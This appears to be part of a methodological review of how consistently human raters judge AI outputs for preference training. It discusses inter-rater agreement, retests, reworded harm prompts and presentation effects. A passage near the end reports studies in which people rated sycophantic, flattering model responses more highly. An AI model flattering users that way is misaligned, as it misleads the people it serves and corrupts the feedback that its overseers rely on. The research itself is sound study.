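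Agreement between raters, measured with a weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This measure treats the answers as steps on a scale and penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance. Two raters who significantly prefer opposite outputs are four steps apart, so their disagreement counts sixteen times as much as one between a tie and a slight preference. Both values are low, even though the measure gives small differences little weight.

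Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, meaning that they chose opposite outputs and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. On 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each output had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. Zhang and colleagues put back the samples with high disagreement that HelpSteer2's original public release had excluded.

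Ordinary error could produce percentages this high. If four raters each pick the better output 84% of the time, with independent errors, all four will agree on only half of the pairs. Three such raters will all agree on 60%. The rate of diverging pairs therefore depends partly on how many people vote, and is weak evidence that raters have different tastes.

To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that they could apply the list consistently.

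| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | A request to pretend to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A comparison of two styles of hot pot, as a list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | A refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
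| Complexity | An explanation of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | A garbled sum that one output declines to work out | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | A question that assumes an ethnic group is privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an output | A question about an algorithm in number theory | 14% | 24% |

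Each column adds up to about 160% because one pair can count under several causes. The samples were small, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The large differences under safety and refusals probably reflect the prompts. MultiPref includes some prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which crowdworkers wrote to provoke harmful answers.

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier researchers found that raters as a group favour long answers, but Zhang and colleagues point out that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. Both can be true, since if 60% of raters want more detail, the group favours long answers even though 40% want less.

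### From a plausible cause to a stable taste

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections rather than annotator errors". Their method cannot establish this, although the causes they list are sensible and reasonable people would disagree about many of the pairs.

The biggest problem is that the list has no category for careless or undecided raters. Its "errors" category covers mistakes in the outputs, such as invented facts. Nearly any two answers differ in length, layout or a similar way, so if a rater misread an answer or clicked at random, anyone looking for a cause afterwards could still attribute the disagreement to such a difference.

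Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement only in pairs that had divided raters, so a comparison group would help. If 38% of the pairs on which everyone agreed also differed noticeably in length, then length differences would have no special connection to disagreement. A researcher could test this by mixing the two types of pair and labelling them without knowing how people had voted.

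The three researchers agreed reasonably well on the causes, given how many combinations of labels were possible, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. This means they could apply their categories fairly consistently, but the categories may not match what the raters were thinking.

Even if we correctly identify why a rater chose an answer, the reason may not be a lasting taste. A rater in a hurry may choose the short necklace answer and want the long one the next day. MultiPref allows a partial test, because its 189 raters judged an average of about 225 pairs each. Someone with a stable taste for brevity should favour shorter answers across subjects.

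Raters can also explain their own choices. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people judged pairs of stories, and some wrote their reasons. One pair split them four to three. A rater in the majority wrote that the losing story was predictable and the other showed a character's mental turmoil through actions. On other pairs that split the raters, they praised a story for its imagery and dialogue or for its focus on the abstract. On a pair with a clearer difference in quality, all seven chose the same story.

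These comments are closer to the judgement than a researcher's later guess, and they suggest that the raters paid attention to different things. They are still weak evidence of stable taste, because people can usually find a reason for a choice once they have made it. Tiredness may also have played a part. Three of the seven raters reported fatigue, and when asked if it would have changed their answers, one said yes and two said maybe.

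In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference between two answers. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa is 0.23 for overall preference, 0.38 for helpfulness, and 0.33 for safety. People may have seen much the same strengths and weaknesses but weighted them differently. Narrower questions may also be easier to answer, which would reduce error for everyone. Either way, some of the disagreement came from the breadth of the question, and a developer who saw only the overall votes might have mistaken it for a difference in values.

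### Twenty-five votes on each pair

A three-to-one split is hard to interpret when there are only four votes. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected many more votes in *Artificial Hivemind*. They used a language model to select about 26,000 real chatbot queries that allowed more than one good answer, and called the collection Infinity-Chat. More than half of the queries asked for creative content, and others asked for ideas, explanations or help with a skill.

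Jiang and colleagues took 50 of these prompts, made ten pairs of outputs for each, and had 25 people judge every pair, marking their preferences as strong or weak. This gave 12,500 judgements on 500 pairs. They also collected 18,750 ratings of single outputs on a five-point scale, from 25 people per output.

With 25 raters per pair, it is possible to distinguish real disagreement from a split caused by chance. If every rater independently picked the better output 84% of the time, about 21 of the 25 would choose it, and fewer than one pair in a hundred would split 15 to 10 or closer. Frequent even splits would mean that many pairs had no difference in quality clear enough for most raters to recognise.

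Jiang and colleagues summarise the votes on each pair by their Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread:

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Here p_k is the share of raters who gave answer k. If all 25 give the same answer, the entropy is 0. If raters split equally among four answers, it is 2 bits. Entropy varied widely across the 500 pairs but was mostly high, and on some pairs raters split almost evenly among all the options. The ratings of single outputs showed a similar pattern.

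Entropy can be high even when raters agree on the winner. If 13 raters strongly prefer A and 12 weakly prefer A, the entropy is about 1 bit. It is also about 1 bit if 13 strongly prefer A and 12 strongly prefer B. The formula ignores the order of the answers on the scale, so it treats a difference in strength of preference the same as a disagreement about the winner.

Jiang and colleagues also used a simpler index of disagreement. They added half the ties to the votes for the more popular output, divided by the total number of ratings, and subtracted the result from 1. This index ignores the strength of preferences, but it has its own problem with ties. If all 25 raters call a pair a tie, they agree that the outputs are equal, yet the pair scores 0.5, the highest possible value and the same as for a pair on which half the raters choose each output.

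When two outputs are nearly interchangeable, scattered votes may reflect indifference instead of strong and varied tastes. This matters because language models often give similar answers to open-ended prompts. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Two models wrote the same sentence when asked for a motto about success and wealth.

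Infinity-Chat shows how votes are spread much better than the usual three or four raters can. But because each person votes only once on a pair, it can't distinguish opposed camps from undecided raters. Jiang and colleagues used it mainly to show that reward models follow average human ratings less closely where people disagree.

### Reliable averages of unreliable votes

People can disagree with each other and still produce an average that would hardly change with different raters. *DIVERGE* (2026), a paper on making search-based answers more varied, reports this contrast for Infinity-Chat. Weighted kappa was 0.44 between two raters' scores for the same output, and 0.61 between a randomly chosen rater and the group average.

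A formula from psychological testing, named after Charles Spearman and William Brown, explains how this works. If two raters' scores have a correlation of r, the average of n raters has a reliability of

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Reliability here means the expected correlation between the average of n raters and the average of another n from the same population. A weighted kappa is close enough to a correlation for a rough calculation. With r = 0.44, the reliability is 0.76 for four raters and 0.95 for 25. MultiPref's lower value of 0.268 gives 0.59 for its four raters and would give 0.90 for 25. Averaging cancels out what is particular to each rater, including genuine tastes, and leaves what the raters have in common.

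This also explains why a machine can match the average better than most people do. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' control over their own decisions, 468 crowdworkers scored 900 responses, with about five people per response. Each person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.320 on alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. OpenAI's model o3 reached 0.583 against the human average. It could do this without better judgement than the crowdworkers, because it only had to follow the general tendency without adding one person's mistakes and tastes.

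Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example of a stable average in *LLMAdBench*. They inserted the same advertisement at four positions in a chatbot's answer: at the front, early, late and at the end. People compared every pair of positions for 258 conversations, with ties allowed. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties, which gave each position a score, with the four scores adding up to 1.

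To check the scores, Ai and colleagues randomly split the conversations in half, fitted the model to each half and correlated the two sets of scores. They repeated this 100 times and used the Spearman–Brown formula to correct for the smaller samples. For overall preference, the reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements had a "Sponsored" label and 0.966 when they didn't.

Individual votes were much less consistent than the overall ranking, which is almost perfectly reproducible. With the label, the end position scored 0.364, the late position 0.252 and the front 0.176. If we ignore ties and the order of presentation, the model predicts that the end would beat the late position in 0.364 / (0.364 + 0.252), or 59%, of decided votes and the front in 67%, so 41% and 33% of the decided votes in these comparisons would go against the ranking.

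The reliability figure shows less than it may appear to, because it comes from a correlation between sets of only four numbers, which will be high whenever one position, such as the front, is consistently unpopular. Ai and colleagues also divided the conversations rather than the raters and kept only one person's answer for each comparison, so their data can't show whether votes went against the average because people differed or because the best position for an advertisement varied between conversations. The Infinity-Chat ratings are better evidence of whether people differ, since 25 people judged the same outputs.

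A high split-half figure helps in deciding where to place an advertisement for the general public, but it is no guarantee of how any particular reader will respond. The same is true of preference data in general, so a developer can have a very reliable estimate of the average vote and still be unable to predict what the next user will choose.

### Summaries, advice and creative writing

People might agree most about summaries, less about advice and least about creative writing. Testing this requires the same raters and procedure for every task. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) come closest to doing this in *HREF*. They gathered 438 prompts of eleven types and compared answers from various models with those of one strong baseline model, which made 1,752 pairs. Four people judged each pair, drawn from a pool of 16 native English speakers with degrees who had correctly judged at least nine of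 ten easy pairs. They could declare a tie and did so 4.9% of the time.

Lyu and colleagues measured how often one rater's answer matched the most common answer among the other three. Across all tasks, it matched 67.0% of the time.

| Task | Example | Agreement with the other three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | Whether tomatoes contain MSG | 59.5% |
| Brainstorming, including advice | What to look for when buying a car | 62.6% |
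| Summarization | A passage of history in one sentence | 63.4% |
| Creative and other generation | A poem about tacos | 66.3% |
| Questions about a supplied text | The first type of anaesthetic used in surgery | 71.9% |
| Extraction | The sizes of ticks, as a numbered list | 73.8% |
| Reasoning over numbers | The rise in sales from January to February | 74.3% |

Agreement was clearly higher on tasks with answers that people can check. Among the open-ended tasks, raters agreed slightly more about generated texts such as poems than about summaries or advice, which was not the expected order. But with an average of about 40 prompts per task, differences of three or four percentage points could easily be chance, so the safest reading is that the three tasks were about equally contentious.

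Open questions have the lowest figure, and many of them have a factual answer. Two correct answers about tomatoes can still differ in length, detail and tone, so raters can judge only those differences. A question can therefore have a single right answer and still be open-ended as a preference task. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people weigh such features differently. The models' answers may instead have been closer in quality on these tasks, and it is impossible to tell from the votes which explanation is right.

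Agreeing with a majority is also easier than agreeing with one other person. If the raters were identical and there were no ties, 67% agreement with the majority of three others would correspond to about 62% between two raters. That is well below the 72% that Stiennon and colleagues found, even though Lyu and colleagues had screened their raters carefully. The gap is especially clear for summaries, where Lyu and colleagues found only 63.4% agreement with the majority. Stiennon and colleagues had trained their raters to a common standard. The rating procedure may therefore affect agreement about as much as whether the task is writing a poem or finding a fact in a text.

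The seven raters in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* agreed little overall when judging stories, but they were unanimous on a pair with a clear difference in quality. Infinity-Chat, which includes many creative prompts, also has some pairs where votes are concentrated and others where they are widely scattered. Agreement seems to vary more within creative writing than it differs, on average, between creative writing and summaries or advice. A developer who wants to know whether votes reflect a shared standard would learn more from the spread of votes on each pair than from the type of task.

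### Agreement on a shared mistake

Even perfect agreement would not show that raters were measuring quality. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts. They noticed that the workers often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work. Raters who never click the link will agree with each other about such an answer, and averaging the judgments of more such raters will give the same wrong result more consistently.

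A simple rule that ignores the content of the answers can also produce substantial agreement. Lyu and colleagues tested a rule that always chose the shorter answer. On questions about a supplied text, it matched the majority of three raters 65.6% of the time, compared with 71.9% for a human rater. Shorter answers to such questions are often better, so the raters may have had good reasons for their choices, but we can't tell from their agreement alone.

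Agreement among language models used as judges is not a reliable check on their accuracy. Ai and colleagues tested eight models on overall preference between positions for unlabelled advertisements. The models agreed with one another 69% of the time, but each matched the human answer on only 50% to 55% of the test questions. Chance variation in single human votes explains some of that gap, but not all of it, because seven of the eight models ranked the end position first, while people preferred to see the advertisement late in the answer.

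## The same person judging twice

Repeating a judgement can distinguish a lasting taste from a guess, if raters don't remember their first answer. Much of the evidence comes from people who happened to judge the same or nearly the same thing twice, rather than planned retests.

### Choices repeated after three days

In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs of responses again with their earlier choices hidden. Both responses in a pair answered one of the participant's own queries, but only one was generated with access to stored personal details.

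| First choice | Same answer preferred again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 75% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% |

People would make the same choice twice on 68% of pairs if they had a usual choice on every pair and made it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. They would also do so if they had a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. The second calculation gives a fixed share of 30% for Converse's policy questions, which were asked about two years apart.

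The intervals come from the standard formula, which assumes independent judgements. Ten people supplied all 75 judgements, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even that formula gives a range of 69% to 87% for how often people make their usual choice. Strong preferences were probably more repeatable than slight ones, but the gap of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 22 points.

None of the 75 judgements had been a tie the first time. The researchers counted a repeat as consistent only if the participant preferred the same answer again, so a switch to "about the same" would have counted as inconsistent. Some of the 24 inconsistent repeats may therefore be switches to a tie rather than to the other answer. Ties would also lower the agreement expected by chance, from 50% to 41% if people called 18% of pairs a tie the second time, as they did in the main data.

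The retest can't show whether the participants had stable tastes of their own, because nobody else judged their pairs. In the datasets with several raters, raters agreed with each other 63% to 77% of the time, so the retest's 68% is compatible with people agreeing with themselves no more often than with strangers. For each participant, the researchers had picked the 15 of 100 candidate pairs that differed most because of the personal details, which ought to have made the choices easier to repeat.

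In response, they dropped all slight preferences, which left 291 of 673 judgements for training and testing their reward model. That is a drastic step to base on 29 repeated slight preferences. The model's accuracy also now applies only to pairs on which people felt strongly.

### Identical answers with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in data that others had collected. Their main source was PRISM, a dataset for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants wrote their own prompts and rated up to four answers at once on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at each later turn.

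Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in which one person had rated answers to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of them, or 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which they counted as inconsistent. But only 65 of the 136 pairs contained the same answer twice. In nearly all the others, the person had given different scores to different answers to the same prompt, as a rating task is meant to let people do. A robustness check in the appendix uses the same similarity threshold but includes 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how the two pools differ, but the larger one probably includes many more pairs of different answers.

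They then kept only the 44 cases in which both the text and the model matched. This was stricter than necessary, since participants couldn't see which model had written an answer. They coded each case by the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. If no preference seemed plausible, they usually classed the case as a non-attitude. If reasonable criteria conflicted, they classed it as a constructed preference. They attributed four cases to confusion or careless reading, including one in which a participant gave a score of 91 to an answer that merely repeated the user's words.

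| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Contested values | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 | 14 | 5 |

The neat relationship between content and class is weak evidence that the classes are meaningful, though Ghafouri and colleagues treat it as support, because they used content to help assign the classes. A coder who assumes that nobody can have a preference about greetings will classify every inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude.

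The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the 44 cases, but the sample included only cases where the scores differed. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't estimate how common non-attitudes are. That would require knowing how many identical repeats got similar scores. One rater can also account for several cases, so the 25 cases don't represent 25 different people. The rater who scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 would account for three, one for each pair of scores.

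The scores may also have depended on the other replies on the screen. A routine greeting could deserve 100 beside three garbled replies and 50 beside three charming ones. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), which reuses PRISM, reports that the answers people chose averaged 81.7 points and the rest 54.1. A language model judge's scores for the two groups differed by only about 5 points. People normally chose the answer they had scored highest, so a large gap would appear even if they had judged every answer in isolation. The gap is therefore weak evidence that they exaggerated the differences to mark a winner. It would be better to test whether identical answers got lower scores when they appeared beside stronger ones. PRISM contains the data for this test, but Ghafouri and colleagues didn't report one.

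Some repeats may have been on the same screen. After the first turn, both answers came from one model, and two replies to a thank-you can easily be identical. A rater who had to choose one of them to continue the conversation might move one slider and leave the other alone. Kirk and colleagues found spikes in the scores at 1, 50 and 100, and attributed the one at 50 to people who hadn't moved the slider. In four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print, one of the scores is exactly 50. Such a score could well mean that the rater had no opinion, but it isn't evidence that an opinion changed over time. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the repeats as separate occasions but don't give the intervals between them. The whole task, including a survey, took 70 minutes on average.

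A rater's scores can also change without changing which answer she prefers. If she scores one answer 90 and another 40, the second can rise to 60 and she will still prefer the first. Some of the inconsistency in scores would therefore disappear if people only had to pick the better answer, though these 44 cases don't show how much.

### The same people two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made a more systematic check by bringing back 530 of the PRISM participants about two years later. Each participant held conversations with four models side by side, ranked the four conversations, and rated each one on a slider. Kirk and colleagues turned the ratings into a second ranking and compared it with the first.

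They measured the match with Kendall's tau, which for four items is

τ = (C − D) / 6

where C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.57. If we ignore tied ratings, about 79% of pairs were in the same order both times. The favourite was the same in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance.

People made both judgements about the same conversations in one sitting, so they had little time to change their minds. But the question format changed, and that alone made Slovic's gamblers reverse their preferences. The 68.8% therefore reflects both careless answers and any real difference between ranking and rating. Its closeness to the 68% from the three-day retest is a coincidence, because one figure comes from choices among four options and the other from choices between two.

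People's general views about AI looked much steadier. In 2023 participants had written a short description of how an AI model should behave, and 92% of those who returned agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But it is easy to agree with one's own words, and 47% edited the text when given the chance. General views also predict particular judgements poorly. In the original dataset, Kirk and colleagues had found only weak correlations between the qualities people called important and the qualities they later gave as reasons for their choices.

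PRISM-X also tests indirectly whether personal tastes are stable. It trained one model on everyone's 2023 ratings and another that adapted to each person's. If the ratings had captured strong and lasting personal tastes, the personalized model should have had a clear advantage. Participants picked its first answer in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5%. After full conversations, they rated it 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. This suggests that the personal part of the old ratings was small or hard to learn. Both models were small by current standards, and PRISM has only about 46 ratings per person, so the result doesn't show that personal tastes are weak.

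### Reworded requests

Ghafouri and colleagues looked at a different kind of repeat using data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, without seeing any model outputs. Nobody saw the same prompt twice here either, but Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts.

Across all seven pairs, a person's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (36%). This figure is misleading because Ghafouri and colleagues thought the two prompts in four of the pairs differed in harmfulness. In one of those pairs, one prompt asks how to gain the trust of children under 12 and the other asks the same about teenagers. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the rater gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered more harmful. The researchers class these answers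 as consistent in their appendix.

The other three pairs are a better test because Ghafouri and colleagues considered the two versions in each pair equivalent. In these pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average score, first version | Average score, second version | Differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
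| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The last two rows have similar percentages but probably different causes. On the reactor prompts, the average fell by 15 points, so many people must have reacted to the wording in the same way. The first version mentions ignoring alarms, and a rater who finds that more worrying might do so every time. On the security prompts, the averages were almost equal, so large individual changes must have gone in both directions and cancelled out. That looks more like unstable judgement, although some people could have had lasting reasons to rate the two versions differently, since one rules out exploiting the weaknesses and the other asks for detailed steps. To find out, researchers would have to show the same people the same wording again.

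In 7.9% of cases, raters scored the more harmful prompt of a non-equivalent pair at least 16 points lower than the other prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of a non-attitude. That interpretation depends on a single researcher's judgment of which prompt was more harmful.

### Whether inconsistent raters change the majority

The most consequential claim in the paper is that inconsistency biases the result. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

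ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / expected variance of an equally large random set of her scores

When a rater's ratio is near 1, her scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Raters with below-median ratios, the more consistent half, gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that inconsistent raters are more permissive.

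Using a ratio of the two variances partly keeps people who score everything as harmful from looking consistent just because their scores have little room to vary. If all of someone's scores lie between 90 and 100, both variances are small, and dividing one by the other cancels the effect.

Strictness can still lower the ratio in another way. Suppose a theme contains five prompts of increasing severity. A strict rater gives all five 100 and gives 0 to many milder prompts elsewhere, so her ratio for the theme is 0. A lenient rater gives 100 to the two worst prompts in the theme and 0 to everything else, so her ratio is above 1. Both apply a fixed standard and would repeat every score on a retest. Their ratios differ because only the lenient rater's cutoff falls within the theme. In mild themes, strictness can raise the ratio instead, so the overall effect depends on the mix of prompts.

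Li and colleagues built their prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should score prompts on the same theme differently. Someone who reacts only to the topic would get a better ratio than someone who reads the details. The ratio therefore doesn't measure inconsistency in the ordinary sense.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the high-inconsistency raters flipped the majority label (harmful or not harmful) on 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix gives different numbers. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority label. Compared with draws from all raters, draws from the low-inconsistency half flipped the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and draws from the high-inconsistency half flipped it on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% is apparently the sum of these two percentages, although only the first measures the effect of removing the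 high-inconsistency raters.

Removing any half of the raters would cause some flips, because many prompts were near the dividing line. Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen borderline cases, and nearly two thirds of the prompts were in the middle of their harm scale. Without a comparison to removing a random half of the raters, the 11.3% is an upper limit on the effect of filtering rather than an estimate of it.

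### Inattention and richer noise models

Carelessness would explain much of this more simply. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear cases, and that they vary with wording and content. But they don't give separate figures for those people, who could pass an attention check and still skim later answers. The link with content in PRISM also comes partly from their own coding. Their strongest evidence is from PluriHarms, where the same people's repeat scores differed by more than 30 points far more often on the reactor and security prompts than on the harmless Goldman Sachs ones. This contrast could also arise because scores near 0 have little room to move.

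The other objection is that statisticians already have models for unreliable raters and ambiguous items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the data but argue that the causes need different remedies. They say a developer should discard a non-attitude, collect a constructed preference more carefully, and repair a confusing question. This argument is persuasive because a better noise model can't recover a distinction that the votes don't contain, as with the 60 to 40 vote that could come from three different populations. They also argue that the errors aren't ordinary noise because they lean towards permissiveness, but this is weaker because it relies on the inconsistency ratio.

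Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent in the study, so developers probably couldn't solve the problem by recruiting different people. The study leaves open how common these problems are in other datasets and whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model.

### The missing retests

Retests of preferences between summaries or pieces of creative writing are hard to find. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) notes that existing benchmarks contain no data on whether their human judges agree with themselves. Its own experiments tested language models as judges. On MT-Bench, a set of paired conversations, the most consistent of three models gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

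People can be consistent about other properties of text. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. Their ratings were highly stable. Similarity is probably easier to judge than quality, because a rater doesn't have to weigh one text's charm against the other's accuracy.

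Ghafouri and colleagues propose adding such checks to ordinary data collection. Raters would see some items again later, some in different words and some in a different order, and would also judge related items that should get compatible answers. In their scheme, failure on exact repeats suggests a non-attitude and failure on rewordings suggests a constructed preference. But a constructed preference can also change between exact repeats, because it depends on what comes to mind. A rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass every repeat, but their ratings would measure something the developer didn't intend.

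Having people repeat some judgements exactly costs little. In one example, five people make 10,000 judgements in total at 50 cents each, and repeating 5% of them adds $250 to the $5,000 budget. Each person then has 100 repeats, enough to estimate a self-agreement rate of 68% to within about 9 percentage points. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but with 20 the margin is about 20 points, which is too wide to reliably distinguish a rater with 68% self-agreement from someone tossing a coin.

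## Experiments that change the presentation or the procedure

Repeat judgements can show that a choice is unstable, but not what changed it. To find the cause, researchers run experiments that keep the substance of the outputs fixed, change one feature, and randomly assign raters to see one version or the other. Random assignment makes the groups similar in their tastes and in how carefully they judge, so if 60% of one group chooses output A and only 45% of the other does, the changed feature explains the gap, apart from sampling error.

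Experiments that change the presentation have to keep the substance fixed, as research on the "AI penalty" illustrates. The AI penalty is the lower opinion people may have of work they believe a machine made. *Know Your Author* (2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from comparing human texts with different AI texts, so either the readers' belief or the writing itself could explain the result. In its own experiment, readers saw the same two pieces of short fiction, with a randomly assigned label that named a human author, an AI author or no author.

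A gap of 15 points means the feature changed at least 15% of choices. It may have changed many more, because raters who switch to A cancel out raters who switch away from it.

Presentation can legitimately affect which response people prefer. A poem is no better for appearing on the left of the screen, but numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, a cautious tone warns the reader not to rely on an answer, and a letter of condolence depends almost entirely on its tone. An experiment can establish that a feature changes people's choices, but whether it should change them depends on the task.

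### Confident and cautious answers

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early experiment on tone. The researchers asked language models for news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. In a hidden instruction, they told the model to respond cautiously, as if it didn't know the topic, or authoritatively, as if it knew the topic very well. In two other instructions, they told it to use simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of the outputs from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error.

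| Version | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of outputs | 12.5% of outputs |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious outputs, but less than a tenth as many in the assertive ones. They ranked the three versions in the opposite order from the researchers, even though they were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Complex language did not have this effect.

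The researchers' percentages come from about 60 outputs per version, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% amounts to roughly eight errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing. The crowdworkers' figures cover about 300 outputs per version and are more reliable.

The effect on overall quality is harder to interpret, because the instructions changed more than the tone. Crowdworkers gave slightly higher scores to assertive and complex outputs and the lowest scores to cautious ones, but the share of refusals also rose from 3.5% without an instruction to 24% with the instruction to be cautious. For a prompt about how to make sloe gin, one model's cautious answer contained a disclaimer about its limited knowledge of sloe gin and a description of ordinary gin, while its assertive answer contained a recipe. A rater who prefers the recipe isn't responding to tone. The finding about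 errors avoids this problem, because it excludes refusals and compares two counts of errors for the same kind of output.

Judgements of separate qualities also influenced each other. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant. They also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt. Raters who dislike an answer apparently expect to find other faults in it.

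Later experiments have studied flattery and agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a sycophantic model's responses about 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, in both hypothetical and live conversations. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use the sycophantic model again. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, found no preference for greater sycophancy. People may welcome agreement more in some situations than in others, so neither result shows how raters behave in general. Sycophancy can also change what a response claims as well as its tone, such as when a model tells a user "you were right" instead of "you were wrong".

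### The name on the text

Researchers can change the label on a text without changing its words. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took English translations of 30 versions and had GPT-4 rewrite the plain story in the same styles. Each of 556 people saw five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the named style, such as Cockney or science fiction.

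| Labels | People who chose the GPT-4 passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Reversed, so that GPT-4's passage carried Queneau's name | 61.5% |

Swapping the labels moved the result by 13.7 percentage points, so at least that share of the choices depended on them. The question was how Cockney a passage was, which doesn't depend on whether a human wrote it. Some literary critics would defend considering authorship in a broader judgment, because they think that who wrote a text, and why, is part of its meaning.

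The label still gave readers some relevant information. It named Queneau, whose book had supplied the styles, so a reader could reasonably treat his version as the standard. Haverals and Martin later tested the neutral labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" only on language models, so the prestige of Queneau's name may explain part of the effect on people. Developers usually avoid this problem by hiding the source of each output.

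### Reading and listening

Developers often train voice assistants on preferences that people gave for written text, but people may judge the same response differently when they hear it. To test this, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, took 100 exchanges, each with two possible responses, from PRISM, the dataset of conversations with 1,500 people. A speech program read the responses aloud in one neutral voice. The researchers randomly assigned raters to read or to listen, and kept 94 who passed an attention check. Both groups received the two responses one after the other, scored each on a slider from 1 to 100 and then chose a winner or a tie. About nine people judged each response in each medium.

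Reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation, was similar in the two groups. This correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses rather than from raters or chance. For a single rater, it was 0.31 for speech and 0.24 for text. For the average of the whole panel, it was 0.81 for speech and 0.74 for text.

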